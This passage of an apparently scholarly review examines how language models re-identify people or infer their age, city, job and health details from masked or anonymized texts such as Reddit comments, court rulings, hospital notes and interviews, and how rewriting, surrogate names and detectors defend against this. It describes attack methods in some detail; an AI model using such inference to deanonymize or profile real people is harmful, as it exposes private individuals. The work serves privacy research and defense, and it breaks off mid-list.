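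Lenient scoring makes the problem worse. Nyffenegger and colleagues count a guess as correct if any part of the name matches, so "Max Orwell" is a correct answer for "George Orwell". If five common first names covered 10% of the people in a test, a model could score 10% by proposing all five every time. They therefore compared their models with two simple baselines, one that guessed names at random and one based on the most common English names. Some models did worse than these baselines.

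A fair measure would subtract the success rate of the best possible guesses made without the text. A guess at a common name is as likely to be right without the masked document as with it, so the document has revealed nothing. Ochs and Habernal did not report such a baseline for their test. It would matter little for the Czech names, of which the model restored only two, but more for places, because a guess of "Prague" in a Czech court notice will often be right.

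### Whether public knowledge should count

Ochs and Habernal treat even general knowledge as leakage. They list the model's familiarity with tourist sights as a limitation of their test, because the masked places were public information. In their view, masking has not failed if the attacker already knew the missing fact or could read it in a newspaper.

Real attackers also have public knowledge, so a test that excludes it can make masked text look safer than it is. The GDPR's test of anonymity, as the EDPB interprets it, does not exclude such knowledge.

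A name in the Swiss rulings may need protection even if a newspaper has already printed it. A newspaper might report that a named man went to prison for fraud, while the masked ruling describes his illness and his divorce. Anyone who matches the two can link his name to facts that the newspaper never printed. Nyffenegger and colleagues report that, over about a decade, Switzerland registered at least 18 requests for name changes after people had re-identified convicts. They attribute these re-identifications to careless media coverage.

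A realistic test would therefore exclude the original document from the model's training data but allow anything else an attacker could know or find. By this standard, the fine-tuned models of Lukas and colleagues had an unfair advantage, unless the attacker can query a model trained on the private originals. GPT-3.5 had no such advantage with the celebrity descriptions, since anyone could use its knowledge of celebrities. But celebrities such as Adele are a poor choice for the test, because hardly anyone in a hospital or court archive is as well documented.

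### Whether only private data can settle the question

Ochs and Habernal conclude that researchers can reliably measure how weak masking is only with private texts that no model has trained on. Public collections of sensitive documents usually have the real details removed already, so researchers cannot check a model's answers. Where the originals are public, a commercial model may have trained on them. Models with fully public training data let researchers check whether a text was in that data, but these models are less capable.

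They also reject synthetic documents. A model that writes them may reproduce real details from its training data. It may also favour the same names as the attacking model, such as "James Smith", which would inflate the success rate. But synthetic text may lack the subtle connections between personal details that an attacker could exploit in real documents, which would lower the rate.

Private data is hard to obtain and even harder to share. Ochs and Habernal asked their university's ethics board for permission to test masking on leaked documents, promising to publish only the method and overall statistics. The board refused because it considered research on leaked personal data without consent illegal for a public institution, and because it feared that a successful method could expose people in documents already released. It suggested using synthetic data instead. A hospital or company could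 allow tests on its own premises, but other researchers could not check the results.

Ochs and Habernal make a good case that measuring how often masking fails on ordinary people's records requires testing those records or very similar ones, but their conclusion is too strong as a general rule. Researchers can reduce contamination by using texts written after a model's release, as Ochs and Habernal did, if the model cannot search the web. Researchers could also pay volunteers to write about their own lives, then keep the originals offline. Interviews and medical records are closer to the documents people want to protect, although published interviews can also end up in training data.

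Using private data would not remove the influence of general knowledge either. A private letter that mentions giant billboards in New York would let a model guess Times Square, just as the video transcript did. Whether that counts as a failure of masking depends on what the researchers assume an attacker may know. Ochs and Habernal accept that the field needs formal definitions of the attacker's abilities and the available data, but they leave that work to others.

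## Personal attributes inferred from anonymized comments

An attacker can sometimes infer a person's age or city from ordinary remarks left unmasked in the text, without recovering the exact words that were masked.

### From a remark to an attribute

Suppose someone posts this invented comment in June 2024:

> I'm finally off nights. I slept on the waterbus, then had a kapsalon for breakfast. The students on my ward weren't even born when the euro coins came in, and I was already finishing primary school!

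The comment contains no name, address or phone number, so a typical detector has nothing obvious to mask. A model could still draw these inferences:

| Attribute | Clue | Inference | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | Finishing primary school when euro coins arrived in January 2002 | About 34 | High, because Dutch pupils finish at about 12 |
| City | A waterbus, and a dish of fries and shawarma invented in Rotterdam | Rotterdam or nearby | Fairly high |
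| Job | Night shifts, a ward, students | Nurse | Medium, because a doctor also fits |
| Income | The guess that the writer is a nurse | Middle | Low |
| Sex | The guess that the writer is a nurse | Female | Very low |

Rotterdam is the best guess for the city because the comment mentions both kapsalon and a waterbus. People eat kapsalon all over the Netherlands, and Antwerp also has a waterbus, so neither clue is enough by itself. The inferences about income and sex depend on the guess about the job. The guess of "female" relies almost entirely on the fact that most nurses are women, but it would often be right.

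### The first large test, on Reddit profiles

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) published the first comprehensive study of how well language models infer personal attributes from text. They sampled 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, using only forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. The study covered eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status.

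The researchers labelled the profiles themselves, recording the attributes they could infer and rating each label from 1 to 5 for certainty and for hardness. They could see which forum a comment came from and search the web for the hardest cases, whereas the models saw only the comments. The main results cover the 1,066 labels with a certainty of at least 3.

The correct answers in this test are the judgements of careful readers, not what the users reported about themselves. The 520 profiles have eight attributes each, which makes 4,160 possible values, and the readers could label only 1,184 (28%). The accuracy figures cover only attributes that a person could already infer, so they don't show how much a model can learn about an average Reddit user.

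One prompt gave the model all of a user's comments and asked it to reason about each attribute, then name its three best guesses. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its three guesses was right for 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). Staab and colleagues estimate that it took about 1/240 of the time a human reader needed, at 1/100 of the cost. Google's models refused about 11% of requests, and Anthropic's about 3%.

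GPT-4 was the best of nine models. Llama 2 got 51% right at 7 billion parameters and 66% at 70 billion. If the labels were independent, that gap would be about seven standard errors, so chance can't explain it. Formatting errors probably don't explain it either, because GPT-4, or a person if necessary, extracted the guesses from badly formatted replies.

Memorization is unlikely to explain the results. The researchers gave the models the beginnings of 720 longer comments and compared the models' continuations with the real ones. The close matches were items such as well-known jokes and web addresses. The researchers could not run this check on Anthropic's models.

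The researchers then masked the comments with a commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, set to remove even low-confidence matches. It replaced names, places, organizations, dates, ages, numbers and words such as "husband" with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%. The next table covers the five attributes the tool was designed to remove: location, age, occupation, place of birth and income. The label counts come from the study's breakdown of its data.

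| Hardness for human readers | Labels | Correct before masking (%) | Correct after masking (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (stated openly) | 187 | 85.0 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 174 | 78.2 | 59.2 |
| 3 | 95 | 77.9 | 64.2 |
| 4 (needs a web search) | 38 | 84.2 | 52.6 |
| 5 | 13 | 69.2 | 61.5 |

GPT-4 got 410 of the 507 labels right before masking (81%) and 274 after (54%), so masking prevented about a third of its correct inferences. Masking worked best on facts that users had stated openly and less well on those that took some reasoning to infer. The smallest drop, at level 5, amounts to one label.

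Later researchers have extended the attack. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) replaces the single prompt with a system of agents called AutoProfiler. *SPARC* (2026) applies the attack to transcribed speech instead of written posts. Other researchers have studied texts that describe several people, which are common in courts and hospitals.

### Texts about more than one person

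Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, built a benchmark called SPIA to measure what an attacker can still infer about everyone in a document. It contains 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 531 short synthetic online posts. Annotators, partly helped by a language model, listed each person and up to 15 kinds of personal fact about them. The tests below use all the judgments and 151 of the posts, which people annotated without that help.

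The attacking model first lists the people in the text and then infers facts about each one. An exact answer scores 1, a less precise one, such as "California" for "Los Angeles", scores 0.5, and a wrong one scores 0. If person i originally had O_i facts and the attacker scores A_i on them, the collective protection rate is

CPR = 1 − Σ A_i / Σ O_i

Suppose a judgment has six facts about the applicant and two about her lawyer. The attacker scores 2.5 on the applicant and 2 on the lawyer, so CPR is 1 − 4.5/8, or 44%. A second measure averages each person's protection, here 58% and 0%, which gives 29%. It is lower because the lawyer counts as much as the applicant despite having fewer facts.

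For each method, the next table compares the CPR with the share of marked text removed. The attacker was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the two prompted methods used GPT-4.1.

| Method | Posts: removed (%) | Posts: CPR (%) | Judgments: removed (%) | Judgments: CPR (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masking by a trained tagger | 88 | 60 | 94 | 33 |
| Redaction by a prompted model | 98 | 80 | 99 | 67 |
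| Paraphrase by a prompted model | 21 | 13 | 56 | 14 |

The tagger removed 94% of the marked text in the judgments, but the attacker could still infer two thirds of the facts because many facts have more than one clue. If a tool masks the word "lawyer" but leaves "representing the applicant", it is still obvious that the person is a lawyer and has a degree. Paraphrasing gave hardly any protection. Its CPR was 13% or 14%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 misses roughly 12% of the facts even in the original texts.

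A low CPR does not necessarily mean that an attacker can identify anyone, because it counts all facts equally and names are only 11% of the facts in the judgments. Inferring that a judge has a degree, for example, does not harm the judge's privacy. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the risk varies by type of fact and that combinations of facts can be dangerous. They cite estimates that sex, birth date and zip code together identify 63% to 87% of Americans, although a text more often reveals an approximate age than a full birth date.

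Contamination could also have lowered the CPR for the judgments, which are public. The synthetic posts describe no real people, and the attacker still inferred about 40% of the facts the tagger had masked. The judgments are about 15 times as long as the posts, which gives an attacker more context, so the difference between the two collections does not measure the effect of contamination.

The benchmark also compares 11 models as attackers, but only on the original, unmasked texts. "Found" is the share of people the model identified, and "right" is its accuracy on facts about those people.

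| Attacker | Judgments: found (%) | Judgments: right (%) | Posts: found (%) | Posts: right (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.8 | 91.1 | 96.7 | 91.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3 | 86.1 | 91.1 | 85.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4 | 90.1 | 95.5 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.6 | 83.1 | 92.5 | 76.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.2 | 88.8 | 97.5 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 84.3 | 70.9 | 91.4 | 72.9 |
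| Gemma 3 27B | 86.4 | 74.3 | 95.3 | 74.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.9 | 51.3 | 61.1 | 56.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.9 | 66.8 | 78.3 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 76.3 | 68.2 | 85.0 | 63.7 |

The larger model did better in every family, with one apparent exception. On the posts, Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate than the 70B version, but its accuracy counts only the people it found, who may have been easier cases. Multiplying the share of people found by the accuracy gives about 48% for the 8B version and 50% for the 70B.

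These texts state many of the facts openly, so the table partly measures careful reading. The researchers tested only Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 on anonymized text. For several of the better defenses, the CPR differed between these attackers by 1.3 to 4.6 points, and the ranking of the defenses was almost identical for all three. Because no small open model was tested on anonymized text, the benchmark can't show whether one would infer much less from it.

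### Rewriting a text until the attack fails

If a model can find the revealing clues, it can also help remove them. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, developed a defense called adversarial anonymization that works in rounds:

1. An attacking model reads the text, infers the author's attributes and explains which clues it used.
2. A rewriting model receives the text and those inferences, and it removes or generalizes the clues while changing as little else as possible.
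3. The attacker tries again on the new version alone, without seeing earlier ones.
4. The process stops when the attacker can infer nothing more or after a fixed number of rounds.

The first attack on the invented comment would pick out the waterbus, the kapsalon, the ward and the euro coins as clues. The rewriter might then produce "Done with night shifts at last. Slept on the way home, then had a greasy breakfast. The students at work are so much younger than me!" A second attack might still suggest a teaching hospital because of the word "students", which the rewriter might then replace with "some people".

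Staab and colleagues tested anonymization on 426 of the shorter Reddit profiles, using GPT-4 to infer the personal attributes. Its accuracy was 86.7% on the original comments and 66.3% after masking with the Azure tool. The 66.3% is higher than the 54% in the earlier study because it includes sex, education and relationship status, which the tool doesn't target. When GPT-4 rewrote the comments to anonymize them instead, accuracy fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five.

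Some of the remaining 41.6% is guesswork. Sex made up 28% of the labels, so tossing a coin for that attribute alone would get about 14% of all labels right. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker wrote that a comment gave no indication of the author's sex, then correctly guessed "male". Precise details were much better protected than broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 inferred the right city in 1.3% of cases, compared with 24.6% after masking, but it still inferred the right country in 46.1%.

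The attacker's explanations help the model that rewrites the texts. When GPT-4 rewrote the texts without these explanations, its accuracy as an attacker after five rounds was about 10 points higher than with them. When Alibaba's Qwen did the rewriting, each larger model gave a better balance of privacy and utility, across five sizes from 4 to 72 billion parameters.

Utility was the average of GPT-4's rating for readability, its rating for preserved meaning, and a measure of word overlap with the original. Masked text scored 0.76, and rewritten text still scored higher after five rounds. Fifty human participants also rated rewritten text above masked text on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.89 to 0.38 for readability and 0.73 to 0.47 for meaning. Part of the difference probably comes from the rows of asterisks in the masked text, which are harder to read than labels such as [CITY].

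The defense works less well when a text describes several people. With GPT-4.1 in both roles, it achieved a CPR of 87% on SPIA's online posts but only 36% on the judgments, where simple redaction by the same model reached 67%. Oh and colleagues had instructed it to protect only the applicant, but this explains only part of the low score, because even the applicant's facts were only 45% protected, compared with 64% under redaction.

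### Doing the rewriting on a local computer

Running the rewriter locally keeps the original text from a commercial provider, but the small models that fit on a local computer tend to damage the text. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Look Twice before You Leap* that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 often flagged details that revealed nothing and then deleted them. In one synthetic post, a data scientist in Dublin described a home office and asked for tips on growing plants indoors. After ten rounds of rewriting, little remained except a remark about comfort and a request for help with plants.

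Their solution has the same model play a third role, an arbitrator. The arbitrator grades each reported clue as high, medium, low or invalid, and the rewriter acts only on the more serious ones. If none remain, the process stops. In the Dublin example, this version removed the city and the profession but kept the story. It also kept the spelling "control centre", which makes an American author less likely.

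The next table shows how often DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with 685 billion parameters, could infer the personal attributes from the anonymized comments. Utility is the average of the scores for readability, preserved meaning and absence of invented details, with a maximum of 1.

| Defender | Synthetic Reddit: attack success (%) | Synthetic Reddit: utility | Health posts: attack success (%) | Health posts: utility |
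| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.4 | 1.00 | 49.4 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 8B, two roles | 19.5 | 0.73 | 15.9 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B with arbitrator | 21.3 | 0.88 | 11.4 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, two roles | 20.6 | 0.83 | 16.6 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with arbitrator | 20.9 | 0.92 | 14.3 | 0.91 |

The arbitrator made the small model's output much more useful on the synthetic posts but lowered privacy by about two points. On real posts about health, it improved both usefulness and privacy. Human judges preferred its version of the synthetic posts to the two-role version in 88% of 250 comparisons. When GPT-4o replaced DeepSeek as both attacker and judge, the arbitrator still increased usefulness on both sets of posts, though only very slightly on the health posts.

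Duan and colleagues used different arbitrator settings for the two kinds of posts, acting on "high" and "medium" clues in the synthetic posts but only on "high" ones in the health posts. Acting only on "high" clues in the synthetic posts would have left attack success at 29.6%. A user with a new kind of text would have to choose a setting without knowing the result. The extra checks also doubled the time per synthetic post, to more than three minutes on a high-end consumer graphics card.

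### Whether the protection survives a stronger attacker

Testing anonymized text with a weak model can make the text look safer than it is. When Staab and colleagues tested comments that GPT-4 had anonymized, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B recovered clearly less personal information than GPT-4 did. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3 Opus recovered about as much as GPT-4 for the first four rounds of rewriting. After the fifth, testing with GPT-4 overestimated the protection by about four points, possibly because GPT-4 had tailored the text to resist its own attacks. However, none of the models tested was much stronger than GPT-4.

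Duan's experiment is a better test because the final attacker was far larger than the model that searched for clues. Replacing Llama with DeepSeek in all three defending roles changed attack success by less than a point on the synthetic posts and made it three points worse on the health posts. A small defender can therefore protect a text fairly well against a much larger attacker, at least when the text is short. The larger defender's main advantage was preserving more of the text.

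This evidence covers only attackers that existed at the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from autumn 2025, and Duan and colleagues state that they can't guarantee protection against future models or attackers with background knowledge. Staab and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that better models strengthen anonymization in proportion to the threat. That is plausible for unpublished text, but once someone has rewritten a comment with a 2024 model and posted it, an attacker can try every new model on the same text.

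### What synthetic profiles avoid and what they distort

Staab and colleagues did not release the real Reddit profiles, because publishing them with labels would expose the users. They released 525 synthetic examples instead, and Duan's "PersonalReddit" results come from these. GPT-4 scored 73.7% on them in the original study. Duan's 44.4% is not comparable, because Duan used a different model and stricter matching rules.

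*A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduces SynthPAI, a larger substitute for the real profiles. GPT-4 wrote 300 profiles, and language-model agents playing these people wrote 7,823 comments in simulated threads. Human readers could barely tell the comments from real ones. Tests of 18 models on SynthPAI led to the same conclusions as tests on the real profiles.

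Synthetic profiles let researchers share data and check one another's work without exposing anyone. They are also useful for studies with human participants, such as *Beyond PII* (2025), which tested how well people can estimate what a model could infer from a text. Because the people in the profiles don't exist, a model can't have been trained on other information about them. That advantage may fade, since newer models may have been trained on SynthPAI, a synthetic dataset that has been public since 2024.

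The comments differ from real ones in ways that could raise or lower accuracy. The agents were told to reflect their profiles strongly without stating any attribute, so the comments may contain more hints than ordinary ones but few open disclosures. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* notes that the users also post less than real Reddit users and write much shorter posts. If a model writes a nurse's comments according to a stereotype, another model with the same stereotype will easily infer the occupation.

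Yukhymenko and colleagues kept an inferred attribute as a label only if it matched the profile behind the comments. This removed cases where a comment suggested the wrong answer, so the data can't be used to estimate how often a confident inference about a real person would be false.

The real portion of the data in *GraphProfiler* (2026) has 93,591 comments by 208 Reddit users who had displayed their age or sex beside their usernames. *GraphProfiler* filtered out comments that disclosed these directly. The answers are self-reported rather than readers' guesses, but they cover only those two attributes and only people willing to display them.

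## Medical records after names are removed

Two recent studies of medical text reach opposite conclusions about sanitization, but their results are compatible because they measured different things. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, measured how much of a patient's story survives, and report that a commercial tool "fails to protect 74% of information" in a set of medical cases. Maier's group, whose study included German hospital letters, tested whether an attacker could work out the missing names. In *The Text Beside the Image*, a blog post about the study, Maier (2026) writes that replacing the names in such text "has become very safe" if enough detectors search for them.

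### What the 74% measures

The medical cases come from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. A typical question describes a patient's age, sex, symptoms and test results. Xin and colleagues masked the cases with Microsoft's Azure tool and simulated an attacker who knows a few facts about a patient and wants to learn the rest:

1. Llama 3.1 8B splits each original case into claims, which are single facts such as "she smokes marijuana a few times a week".
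2. The attacker receives three of these claims, chosen at random and reworded.
3. A search program finds the closest match to each claim among the masked cases. The case with the most matches wins.
4. Llama 3.1 8B compares that case with the original, claim by claim, on a three-point scale from "identical" to "unsupported". It grades each claim five times and keeps the most common grade.

The grades are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged. If six of ten claims survive, two survive in part and two are missing, the average is (2 × 0.5 + 2 × 1)/10 = 0.3, and the leak is 70%. Azure's tool scored 0.26, which gives the 74% leak.

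Without sanitization, the same attack scores 0.15, a leak of only 85%, partly because the search sometimes finds the wrong case. The tool therefore reduced the leak by 11 percentage points. Elsewhere in the paper, the corresponding scores are 0.30 and 0.24, which would make the reduction only 6 points.

Most of what survived is symptoms and findings, which make up most of an exam case and which the tool is supposed to keep. A tool could therefore score perfectly on this privacy measure only by deleting the case. A model answered 67% of the exam questions correctly from the masked cases, compared with 69% from the originals and 44% with no case description.

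Xin and colleagues also tested differential privacy, applying it to model training rather than to individual words. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the original cases and had it write new ones. In some runs they added noise during training so that no single case could influence the model much. Without noise, the attack still recovered 48% of the information, but the researchers had given GPT-2 each exam question and its answer, which probably reveal part of the case. With noise at ε = 1,024, the attack recovered 10%.

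The noisy model's cases were nearly useless. Accuracy on the exam questions was 42%, slightly worse than with no case description. One generated case contradicts itself, describing a normal physical examination but tenderness throughout the back, arms and legs. As with DP-Prompt, the privacy budget is too large to guarantee much privacy, so the low leak probably came from the damage to the text. Tightening ε to 3 only reduced the leak from 10% to 8%. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and a stronger model might write more useful cases at the same privacy budget.

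### Learning a fact and identifying a patient

Xin and colleagues' attacker starts with a known person and looks for that person's record, rather than trying to name an unknown record. This is a realistic threat. A coworker who knows that Nora Feldt broke her wrist on King's Day, just before turning 40, might find her in a hospital's masked records and read about her depression.

MedQA is a poor test of how often this attack would work in practice. Its patients are not real people, and exam writers have reason to make each case distinctive, whereas a large hospital has many patients with similar records. The attacker's three facts also come straight from the record and can include things an acquaintance would not know, such as what a doctor heard in the patient's lungs. After Azure's masking, the search found the right case 79% of the time with three random claims. It succeeded 62% of the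 time with the first three claims, which often give the age, sex and main complaint, and 82% with the last three, which are often laboratory results.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tried to identify real patients from 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients of a New York hospital, after masking the notes with Philter, a widely used program for clinical text. They fine-tuned BERT to predict six facts from a masked note: the patient's sex, neighbourhood, type of insurance and local income level, and the year and month of the note. The attacker finds everyone in the hospital's database who matches the predictions and picks one at random. If the matching group includes the right patient half the time and has 150 people, the attack succeeds 0.5/150 = 0.33% of the time.

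BERT predicted patients' sex with more than 99.7% accuracy. Safe Harbor lets hospitals leave sex in the records, so this is not a failure of masking. The full attack identified the right patient only 0.34% of the time, even with the best combination of settings tested and a database that covered all the patients. Guessing the most common value of each fact succeeded 0.0091% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues point out that an attacker who correctly identified 0.34% of the patients in MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records that researchers share, would identify about 170 people. The attacker would also name the wrong person for some 50,000 others, with no obvious way to tell which names were right. But the rate could be much higher if a patient has a rare disease or the attacker knows more about the patient, for instance from social media.

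### Thirteen detectors on German hospital letters

*The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026) is the Erlangen preprint behind Maier's blog post. It measures detection, usefulness and re-identification on the same documents. The medical documents are 400 German cardiology discharge letters. The real names had already been removed, so the researchers inserted invented ones, which let them check every answer. They also used court judgments, Enron emails, and a collection of news and other texts.

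They ran 15 detectors, including eight language models, and recommend combining 13 of them. The combination replaces any word that at least one of the 13 flags, so it finds nearly every name but also replaces many harmless words.

| Texts | Personal names found (%) | Other words replaced by mistake (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discharge letters | 99.98 | 13.1 |
| Court judgments | 99.58 | 15.0 |
| News and other texts | 93.52 | 6.8 |
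| Enron emails | 99.06 | 37.7 |

In the discharge letters, the detectors missed one of 2,800 mentions of a person. The researchers also ran three programs on the altered letters to see how useful the text remained. One program tags names and other entities. Agreement between its tags on the altered letters and on the originals was 0.611 out of 1 with surrogates but only 0.004 with placeholders, mainly because the program never tags "[PERSON]" as a name. Scores fell much less on the other two tasks. A program that extracts medications scored 0.371 out of 1 on the originals, which is already poor, and 0.346 when text flagged by any of the 15 detectors was replaced. The score for sorting passages into the sections of a letter was 0.749 on the originals, and it fell by 0.072 with surrogates and 0.038 with placeholders.

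One attack matched surrogates to real names by frequency. If "Visser" is the most common surrogate, an attacker might guess that it stands for the most common real surname. This attack, using a public list of name frequencies, identified nobody in any of the four collections. Another attack compared the words around each surrogate with the words around a known person's name in other documents. On the original Enron emails, this method ranked the right person first in 72.0% of attempts. After the names were replaced, it succeeded in 0.9% of attempts, or 3.9% if the attacker trained a model for the task. A random choice among the 3,697 candidates would succeed in 0.03%.

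Maier concludes that the leak comes from identifiers the detectors missed, not from the surrogates that replaced the others. The Enron results support this. When the researchers replaced a word only if at least two detectors flagged it, the share of names found fell to 83.1%, the number of names left in clear text rose from 152 to 1,816, and the untrained attack's success rate rose to 5.1%.

For medical text, the evidence that this is "very safe" is much weaker. The word-comparison attack succeeded only 2.7% of the time on the discharge letters even before any replacement, because over half of the people appear in only one letter and the letters all use similar language. Its failure after replacement is therefore almost uninformative, as the preprint acknowledges. The names in the letters were also invented, while the other names in the study belonged to real people, so a model could not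 infer the letters' names from a patient's history or recall them from its training data.

The researchers did not try to identify the real patients from their medical details, and they deliberately left all the dates in. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards Both Miss* (2026) warns that, among children with cancer, a named specialist clinic, a rare diagnosis and a treatment date can together identify a record. In addition, 9.5% of the letters still contained an identifier other than a date. Maier's claim is well supported for detecting names in these letters, but the study does not show that the patients are anonymous.

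### What a single detector finds

Few hospitals will run 13 detectors, and one of the best-known new ones, OpenAI's Privacy Filter, performs much worse on medical text than on its headline benchmark. OpenAI (2026) released it in April 2026 with public weights. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token, and it can run on a laptop. It labels eight kinds of detail, including names, addresses, phone numbers, private dates and passwords.

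The table shows its results on synthetic text. Recall (R) is the share of personal details it found, precision (P) is the share of its detections that were correct, and F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R). OpenAI's figures here are calculated over individual tokens. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested it independently on 32 benchmarks and counted a detection only if its boundaries were exactly right.

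| Test | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | F1 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General benchmark, OpenAI | 98.0 | 94.0 | 96.0 |
| Medical and legal questions, OpenAI | 79.5 | 41.4 | 54.5 |
| The same after fine-tuning on 10% of the training data | 96.0 | 96.3 | 96.2 |
| Medical questions, Uppala | 81.8 | 32.4 | 46.4 |

The low precision is partly due to the answer key, which labels only the details of the person asking the question, so masking a relative's name counts as an error. The recall figures are more worrying, since the filter missed about a fifth of the labelled details. Privacy Filter also depends heavily on the surrounding words. It found 92% of phone numbers that followed a phrase such as "my home landline number", but only 32% of those that stood alone.

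OpenAI's detector also has difficulty with real notes. Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026), in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, tested several detectors on 300 Dutch hospital notes. OpenAI's found 72.1% of the identifying text, while a small model they had trained on notes from the same hospital found 98.9%. A similar model trained only on synthetic notes found 96.1%, so a hospital without annotated records could still do much better than OpenAI's general tool. Qwen3 8B, a general-purpose language model, found 84.2%. On notes from a family practice, OpenAI's detector also removed 11.5% of the non-identifying text.

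Some of the gap may come from different definitions. OpenAI trained the filter to keep context it does not consider strongly linked to a person, but a hospital may want to remove all such context. In its announcement, OpenAI says Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool" and recommends human review and further training for medical text. OpenAI also warns in the model card that the filter may miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions and initials.

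### Hiding a missed name among false ones

If a detector misses some names, replacing the ones it finds with surrogates (invented names) can make the misses harder to notice. Suppose a letter mentions Nora Feldt four times and the detector finds three. With placeholders, the remaining "Feldt" is obviously real. If the other mentions read "Clara Visser", a reader can't be sure which name is false, or whether the names belong to two people. Researchers call this hiding in plain sight. Stanford uses it for clinical notes, according to *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research*.

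The method is weaker if every mention of a person gets the same surrogate. A reader who realizes that the whole letter is about one patient will see "Visser" three times and "Feldt" once. Since the software gives each person only one false name, "Feldt" is probably the real one, and the reader can then link it to every other document about "Clara Visser". *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of existing systems. However, consistent names make the text more realistic and let researchers follow a patient over time.

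An attacker can also imitate the defender's software. In a parrot attack, the attacker trains a detector on the released text, in which nearly all the names are surrogates, and then looks for names that the new detector misses. The original detector may have missed the same names.

Surrogates can also mislead a language model prompted to recall or infer the missing name. Maier and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a passage with one person marked and asked it to pick the right name from ten candidates. A random choice would be correct 10% of the time.

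| Texts | Correct with surrogates (%) | Correct with placeholders (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discharge letters | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| Court judgments | 11.0 | 34.0 |
| News and other texts | 29.0 | 63.0 |

The researchers suggest that the model can still recall a person from its training data when a placeholder replaces the name, but that a false name suppresses this recall. The model did best on the texts most widely copied online, which fits this explanation, although people in the news are also better known in general.

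This protection depends on the attacker treating the surrogates as real. When the researchers told the model how the surrogates worked, its success on the court judgments rose from 11.0% to 16.5%. An attacker could also turn each surrogate back into a placeholder. Maier and colleagues confirmed that this reproduces the placeholder version of the judgments exactly, so anyone who can locate the surrogates can expect the 34% success rate for that version. The surrogates in Patsakis and Lykousas's celebrity test had the same weakness.

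### No recoveries in 100 queries

The software in *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) runs on the user's computer. It replaces personal details in a chatbot question with surrogates before the question is sent, then puts the real details back into the answer. In a test of 100 questions containing 196 personal details, Claude Haiku acted as the attacker. The prompt stated that the details were false and listed the types the software had replaced. Claude recovered none of the originals. With placeholders instead of surrogates, it recovered one name and two places.

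Zero successes do not mean that the risk is zero. If each question has the same chance p of revealing something, and the questions are independent, the chance of seeing no success in 100 is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%

The trial therefore rules out a rate above about 3% per question, with 95% confidence. It does not show that surrogates are better than placeholders, because even if the two methods were equally good, all three recoveries would come from the placeholder text about one time in eight.

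The bound also covers only questions like those in the test. Claude Sonnet wrote them around invented personal details, so they describe nobody Claude could have read about. Jathanna also excludes cases where context identifies someone, such as being the only radiologist at a particular hospital, and medical records contain many details of this kind.

Jathanna argues that a larger model would do no better, because the surrogate is random and has no statistical connection to the original. That is true of the surrogate, but the rest of the question can still contain clues. Claude worked out two of 17 places when they were replaced with placeholders, and the same clues were presumably still there when they were replaced with false places. Jathanna also tried the larger Claude Sonnet on just 20 questions, and it recovered nothing. By the same calculation, that result is compatible with a success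 rate of up to 14%.

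## Masked interviews with and without web search

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing names and other identifying details. By January, Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had used widely available language models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, also identified six of the scientists, and Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, identified nine of 33. None of these researchers had the interviewees' real names, so they had to judge for themselves whether their matches were correct.

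*AgentDoxx*, which Jianing Wen and Tianshi Li published in October 2026, avoids this problem by using synthetic interviews based on real people whose identities the researchers know. Wen and Li also ran some models with and without web search, to distinguish what a model can work out using only the interview from what it finds online.

### Interviews with known subjects

They made the interviews as follows:

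1. Collect people from r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people say who they are and invite questions. Keep the 822 whose posts linked to at least one usable web page about them.
2. Have a language model extract facts about each person from those pages.
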